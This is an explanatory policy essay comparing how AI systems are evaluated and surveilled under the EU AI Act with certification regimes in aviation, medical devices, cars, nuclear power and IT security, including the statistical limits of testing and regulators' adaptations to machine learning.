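Market surveillance authorities have much broader powers than most private evaluators. Under EU market surveillance law, they can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, and buy samples under a false identity. The AI Act also gives them full access to the documentation, training data and test data of high-risk systems. They can get source code only if they show that they need it to assess conformity and that tests and audits based on other material have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

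An authority that finds a fault can order the provider to correct it, withdraw the product or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers copies that users already have. The Act defines a recall to include disabling those copies, which suits software. The manufacturer could switch off version 3.3 in every hospital within hours, which was not possible with PIP's implants because they were inside patients.

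Authorities can't inspect everything, so they depend on reports. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Medical devices follow their own reporting rules for harm to health. Reporting works for harm that people notice and connect to the product. But hospitals seldom notice when software misses a collapsed lung, and rejected applicants see only a rejection email, so they have little way to connect the harm to the software.

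Not all the authorities were ready in 2026. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the EU AI Act, found that it was clear which national authorities were responsible in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power, on 2 August, to demand access to the most capable models. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

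The Commission's AI Office now acts as the market surveillance authority for some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as medical devices. The office can enter and seal premises in the EU, question staff, appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. An auditor appointed under these powers would not have to worry about losing access after a bad report.

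### Checking before sale or after

Self-assessment with strong surveillance has some advantages over prior approval, and the EU already relies on it for most ordinary goods, including kettles. Under prior approval, an evaluator examines a product once, often on the basis of what the manufacturer chooses to show. Surveillance lets regulators check the version people are actually using, which is useful for software that changes every week. Prior approval also takes time, and patients lose out if a good product reaches hospitals late.

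The argument depends on deterrence. Suppose a provider saves an amount $s$ by skipping a proper assessment and faces a penalty $F$ if the authorities catch it. Skipping doesn't pay if the chance of being caught, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{s}{F}$$

If a proper test costs €200,000 and the fine is €2 million, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to make the expected fine match the cost of the test. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, whichever is higher, so a small chance of detection looks sufficient to deter a large company. For small companies, however, the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million faces at most €60,000, which is less than the cost of the test, so fines alone would not deter it even if detection were certain. An order to stop selling might deter it, since that could end the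 business.

Detection is the weaker half, and in New York it was close to zero. In Gujarat, by contrast, accurate reports and a regulator that punished the worst offenders reduced pollution. Surveillance of a job-screening tool could work if authorities regularly took the provider's logs and calculated impact ratios themselves without waiting for complaints, because 10,000 decisions often reveal bias that no single applicant can see.

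The main objection is that some harm cannot be undone. Suppose 500 hospitals use the X-ray software, each sees ten collapsed lungs a month, and a new version finds 89 percent of them where the old one found 94. It misses 250 more patients every month. If surveillance takes six months to discover the fault, the new version will have missed 1,500 more patients, and a fine won't help them. A test on 500 cases before release, with a pass mark of 92 percent, would have had about a 98 percent chance of stopping that version. But if a new version is five percentage points better and approval delays it by six months, 1,500 patients whom it would have flagged wait in the ordinary queue. Prior testing is most useful when it is quick and a bad version would otherwise go undetected for a long time.

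The objection is much stronger for a model that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, a withdrawal or recall can't reach them all. Incident rules don't help much here either. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with California's SB 53, which found that neither law requires reports of near misses or has a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. They found the same gaps across their own sample. The AI Act does mention irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but only as a type of incident to report after it happens.

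If the requirement for an outside evaluator depended on whether harm could be undone, the X-ray software would still need one, while the job-screening tool could perhaps do without if authorities examined its logs. The most capable general-purpose models would need one most. The AI Act requires their developers to evaluate them before release but does not itself require outside evaluation.

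## How aviation, medicine, cars, nuclear power and IT security compare

Several older industries face much stricter outside evaluation than AI does, but the arrangements differ. An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design before the airliner carries passengers, whereas an American carmaker certifies its own cars. People who want governments to regulate AI "like aircraft" or "like cars" are therefore asking for very different things.

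### Aircraft software

Authorities approve an aircraft as a whole, including its software. Most developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities accept as a way to meet their rules. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. Software whose failure could cause a crash gets level A, software whose failure would be a minor nuisance to the crew gets level D, and software with no effect on safety, such as the program that plays films, gets level E.

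Each level has a list of objectives, which are results the developer must be able to demonstrate, for example that every requirement has a test. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. At level A the developer must meet 30 of the objectives "with independence", compared with 2 at level D. Independence here means only that someone other than the author checks the work, and that person may be a close colleague. Under ISO/IEC 17000, this is still first-party assessment. The authority's engineers, or company staff acting for the authority as at Boeing, provide the outside check by reviewing plans, samples of work and test results at several stages.

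Level A also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program opens a valve when the aircraft is on the ground and either of two switches is on, the tests must show this for all three conditions. If the requirements-based tests never exercise some piece of code, the developer has to explain what that code is for.

After a change, the developer works out which parts of the software it affects and repeats the checks on those parts. The authority must approve significant changes. These safeguards don't protect passengers if the requirements themselves are wrong. The software behind the 737 MAX crashes largely did what its specification called for.

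### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the EU, a notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system and technical files, including clinical evidence, against the legal requirements for safety and performance. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about significant changes and, for the riskiest devices, wait for its approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such devices itself. A manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale. Since 2019, the FDA has used this comparison to clear software that flags collapsed lungs. The comparison is convenient, but if the older product was mediocre, the new one can be mediocre too and still be cleared.

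A new review for every change suits hip implants better than software. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol that sets out how it will develop, test and release them, with pass marks
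- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The manufacturer of the chest X-ray software might plan to retrain its model each quarter with more images from portable machines. Its protocol could require each new version to flag at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs in 500 new cases, and to do no worse than the cleared version on images from fixed machines. The risk assessment would explain how improving results on one type of machine might worsen them on the other. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release the retrained versions without a new application. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms, as in version 3.3, would require a new application unless the plan covered it.

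The FDA has approved the test protocol, but the manufacturer runs the tests itself, without the FDA observing. The protocol has to limit the number of attempts, because if the manufacturer tests enough candidate versions, an inadequate one will probably pass by luck. A good protocol would require the manufacturer to choose its candidate before opening the test data.

### Cars: approval in Europe, self-certification in America

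A European carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A designated technical service, often a private testing company, runs or witnesses the tests, and a national authority grants the approval, which is valid across the EU. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building the car as approved. If the carmaker changes something the approval covers, it has to apply for an extension.

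American carmakers have certified their own compliance with federal safety standards since the 1960s. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them, investigates defects and can order recalls. American emissions rules, by contrast, require government approval before sale, but this did not stop Volkswagen from selling cars that detected the emissions test and cheated on it.

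Carmakers on both continents also use ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. They grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Steering that locks at high speed would get the strictest grade, D. At grade D, the person who assesses the safety work must be independent of the department that did it, but may work for the same company.

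A camera that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may have no fault in this sense, since every part works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. In driving software that has learned from examples, they are likely to be more common than faults.

### Nuclear plants and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. The operator of a British nuclear plant writes one and remains responsible for it, and the regulator decides whether it is convincing. For example, an operator might claim that the reactor will shut down if a coolant pump stops, argue that either of two separate systems can trigger the shutdown, and support that argument with test records and design analysis.

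For computer-based safety systems, the British nuclear regulator expects two kinds of evidence. The operator must show that the developers worked to high standards and commission independent checks of the finished product, such as code analysis and statistical tests. At Sizewell B, a simpler, hard-wired system backs up the computerised protection system. The operator grades later modifications by how much they could affect safety, and the most significant need the regulator's agreement. The operator also reviews the whole safety case at least every ten years.

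The main advantage of a safety case is that someone has to write down what the evidence is meant to prove. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) recommends that developers of any critical software start from explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray software claims that no patient will wait dangerously longer because of it. A detection rate doesn't support that claim, because false alarms push other patients down the queue, including those whose collapsed lungs the software missed. The manufacturer needs evidence about how long queues get at night.

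A safety case can also look thorough and still be bad. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case rested on the assumption that it was safe because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger that destroyed it. People who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find supporting evidence. A sensible remedy is to have an outsider argue the opposite.

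### IT security and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria scheme covers security products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a security target, which names the threats, the protections, and the exact product version and configuration. Government buyers and industry groups can write a protection profile, which is a standard set of requirements for a type of product. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate.

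There are seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, the laboratory mostly tests functions from the outside. At level 4, it also studies the design and some of the source code and looks for ways to break in. At level 7, the developer must support the design with mathematical proof. A higher level means evaluators examined the vendor's claims more closely, but those claims may still be modest. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002, under assumptions that included well-managed users who were not hostile. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

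A level 4 evaluation can take a year or two and cost several hundred thousand dollars. After a minor change, the vendor can keep the certificate by filing a short report, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Customers may then have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes.

| Field | What evaluators examine | Against what | Main evidence | Who decides | After a change |
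|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Software as part of an aircraft | Airworthiness rules, usually through DO-178C | Traced requirements, reviews, tests | Aviation authority, partly through company staff | Repeat the affected checks; approval if significant |
| Medical devices | The device and its maker's quality system | Safety and performance rules; in the US, often an existing device | Clinical data, tests, risk analysis | Notified body in the EU, FDA in the US | New review if significant, unless a US change plan covers it |
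| Cars | A vehicle type | UN and EU rules, or US federal standards | Tests, factory checks, safety analysis | Authority in Europe, manufacturer in the US | Extended approval, or new self-certification |
| Nuclear plants (UK) | One plant on one site | Licence conditions and the regulator's principles | Safety case | National regulator | Review graded by risk; full review every ten years |
| IT security | One version in one configuration | Security target or protection profile | Tests, design documents, code, attempted attacks | Licensed laboratory and national body | Short report or new evaluation |
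| Leading general-purpose AI | Usually one model | Mostly the developer's policy, plus a few general legal duties | Benchmarks, attempted misuse, some documents | Mostly the developer | Mostly up to the developer |

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

All of these industries test their products. The reason they ask for so much other evidence is mostly arithmetic.

Suppose a product fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

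$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 clean trials, for example, the true rate could still be about 1 percent.

Aviation authorities want any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft. A single failure would mean starting again with a larger target for failure-free hours.

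At NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli reached an even larger figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that, for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours for the first failure. That is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

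They also examined two apparent ways around the problem. In the first, developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

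The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence either, because if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of tests will probably show no shared failure.

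The argument applies only to very low failure rates. A nuclear protection system may need to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that rarely receives an input, if they can simulate those inputs quickly. The X-ray software is even easier to test, because nobody expects it to find more than about 94 percent of collapsed lungs.

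A popular AI service is used so often that even a low failure rate produces many failures. If it passes 10,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If the language model that marks the answers detects only 60 percent of failures, the figure rises to 500,000. Automated tests make 3 million trials affordable for some products, and if none of those failed, the upper limit would fall to 1,000 failures in a billion uses. But these estimates hold only if the trials resemble real use, and random trials don't resemble deliberate attacks.

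Records from real use can help, at least with moderately rare failures. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a robotaxi company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take two years to cover that distance. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the company changes the driving software, unless it can argue that the change made nothing worse.

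According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The remaining evidence, such as reviews, traced requirements and backup systems, concerns design and process and doesn't produce a failure rate. No one can calculate from 71 completed objectives that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours, and researchers have struggled to show how much the most expensive level A tests contribute. The good safety record of airliners is encouraging, but pilots, maintenance crews and accident investigators deserve much of the credit.

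### Assumptions that machine learning strains

Evidence about design and process supports confidence in a product only under certain assumptions. With conventional systems, engineers can take several of these assumptions more or less for granted.

Engineers usually know the conditions in which a product will operate, such as the range of temperatures and pressures for a pump. Aviation guidance now calls for an equivalent description for learned components, called an operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain sets out the conditions in which the component must work as expected and guides the choice of training data. The X-ray software could have a reasonable domain covering adults, certain views of the chest and a list of machines, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable boundary. Even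 X-ray images vary in ways that no list captures, and a patient with an unusual implant may meet the written conditions but be unlike anything in the training data.

Traceability is a bigger problem. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement. Nobody can do this with the weights of a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for two helicopter makers and an equipment supplier that want to certify such systems, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The rule that tests must exercise every part of the code also stops being useful. Every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so one test case can achieve 100 percent coverage and show almost nothing.

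Engineers rely on backups because physical parts with separate power supplies and housings mostly fail independently, but two neural networks trained on similar data may not. Suppose a hospital runs two X-ray products, each of which misses 6 percent of collapsed lungs. If their misses were independent, both products would miss about 4 in every 1,000 collapsed lungs. If half of the cases missed by one were also missed by the other, both would miss 30 in 1,000. A simple conventional program is a better backup where one exists. For example, such a program can reject a cruising altitude that the aircraft cannot reach, but no simple program can tell whether a chatbot's medical advice is right.

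The last assumption is that the product changes slowly enough for evidence about it to stay accurate. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, in which developers train, test and retrain, and aviation standards, under which they finish and document one phase before starting the next. Freezing the trained model solves much of the problem for an aircraft component, but is harder to imagine for a leading AI service. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about such a system can become misleading within days or weeks.

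### How aviation regulators have adapted

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, began by writing general guidance. The guidance centres on learning assurance, which extends the usual evidence about development to cover data and training. Because nobody can trace a requirement to individual weights, the developer records where the data came from, how it checked the labels, and which training run produced the model on the aircraft. It must also test the model on separate data and give a numerical estimate of how well the model's performance will carry over to new inputs.

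A draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, sets out a similar sequence. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. Verifying it on that hardware matters because a network that worked well on the developer's powerful computers may give slightly different outputs on a small processor. The draft also relies heavily on DO-178C, so the older methods still cover the conventional code around the model.

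In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would not at first accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, because some of the methods needed to justify them did not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labels, it would accept only the lowest level that carries requirements. Developers could not avoid these limits by treating the learned part as a minor piece of a more critical system.

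The guidance is slowly becoming law. EU authorities work most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the industry rules for aircraft and cars, rather than applying them directly. EASA made its first formal proposal, on assurance, human factors and ethics, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that generative AI is among the techniques left for later. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

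In June 2026 EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on advanced automation that operates with no person present. The technical guidance is further along than the binding rules, which seems the right order for a field whose methods are still uncertain.

The American FAA started from individual products. It prefers to use existing rules where they work and to settle new questions case by case. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will begin with learned AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe an early case from that company. Collins used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. The pilot still makes the decision, so the function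 belongs at level D.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the history of its training data, and test results. The two then agreed in an official document on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The case shows that a conventional regulator can handle a neural network, but it was a very easy case because the task is narrow, a mistake does little harm, and testers can compare the network with an algorithm that already does the job.

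EASA's approach gives developers more warning of what they will have to prove, while the FAA learns sooner whether its demands are practical. Neither agency has solved the problem of the most critical functions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review which found that no single method is enough at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, monitoring during use and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

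### How car regulators have adapted

Car regulators have paid more attention to how the whole vehicle behaves than to how its neural network was trained. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving and sent it to its parent body for adoption. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, to test on tracks and roads, and to keep reporting once the cars are in use. This approach draws as much on nuclear regulation as on traditional type approval, which used a fixed list of tests that carmakers could prepare for.

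ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, partly fills the gap that older car standards leave in how to assess the learned parts of a system. It covers the choice of data, the training and testing of a model, and the argument that the result is safe enough. Carmakers can use it to support a safety case, but it doesn't set a general pass mark.

The United States has kept self-certification. No federal standard sets a driving test for automated cars, so a company needs no federal approval of its driving software if the vehicle meets the ordinary standards. NHTSA relies on crash reports and recalls. In June 2025 it renewed its crash-reporting order for automated driving but relaxed some terms. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 robotaxis after some had illegally passed stopped school buses. The problem came to light on public roads, although a test before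 release could have included a stopped school bus.

### How much AI can copy

Brundage and colleagues want AI to adopt good practice from mature industries quickly. They observe that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, a difference that is hard to justify by risk. Some practices would transfer easily. A developer can state its safety claims explicitly, have someone other than the author check the evidence, and work out which findings a change to the system has undermined. Aviation also has confidential systems for reporting near misses, and setting one up for AI would require no new science.

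Rapid change has not prevented outside auditing in other sectors, which weakens the objection that AI moves too fast for it. Stein and colleagues chose their nine auditing regimes from critical sectors with especially fast innovation, judged by patents. But under the Common Criteria, an evaluation can take longer than the interval between important updates, so the evaluated version can be out of date before the evaluation ends. Pre-agreed change plans suit software better, provided that someone can say in advance what will change. A regulator can assess a plan to retrain on more images from portable machines, but not a plan to make the model more capable at everything.

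The more serious objection, which is largely correct, is that the older regimes depend on assumptions that don't hold for general-purpose models. An evaluator who fills in a DO-178C-style checklist for a chatbot will produce many documents, but none that trace a requirement to a mechanism or define the limits of the conditions of use. A safety case is more adaptable because it can draw on whatever evidence exists, and Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which METR reviewed, already resembled one. But the format can't make up for missing evidence, as the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft showed.

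The objection is much weaker for the X-ray software. The model can stay unchanged between releases, its task is narrow, and the required detection rate is low enough to test. A hospital doesn't need to know what each weight does if the software has found 94 percent of collapsed lungs in a large, representative sample and a radiologist still reads every image. Medical regulators already assess such products reasonably well.

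General-purpose models should still face outside evaluation, even though the old methods don't fit them. When EASA found that it couldn't assess learned components well enough for the most critical functions, it kept them out of those functions. A hospital regulator could likewise let a general-purpose model draft letters that a doctor reads but not change drug doses by itself. Such restrictions work only where someone controls the use, as an aviation authority does by grounding aircraft, so they can't contain a model that anyone can download.
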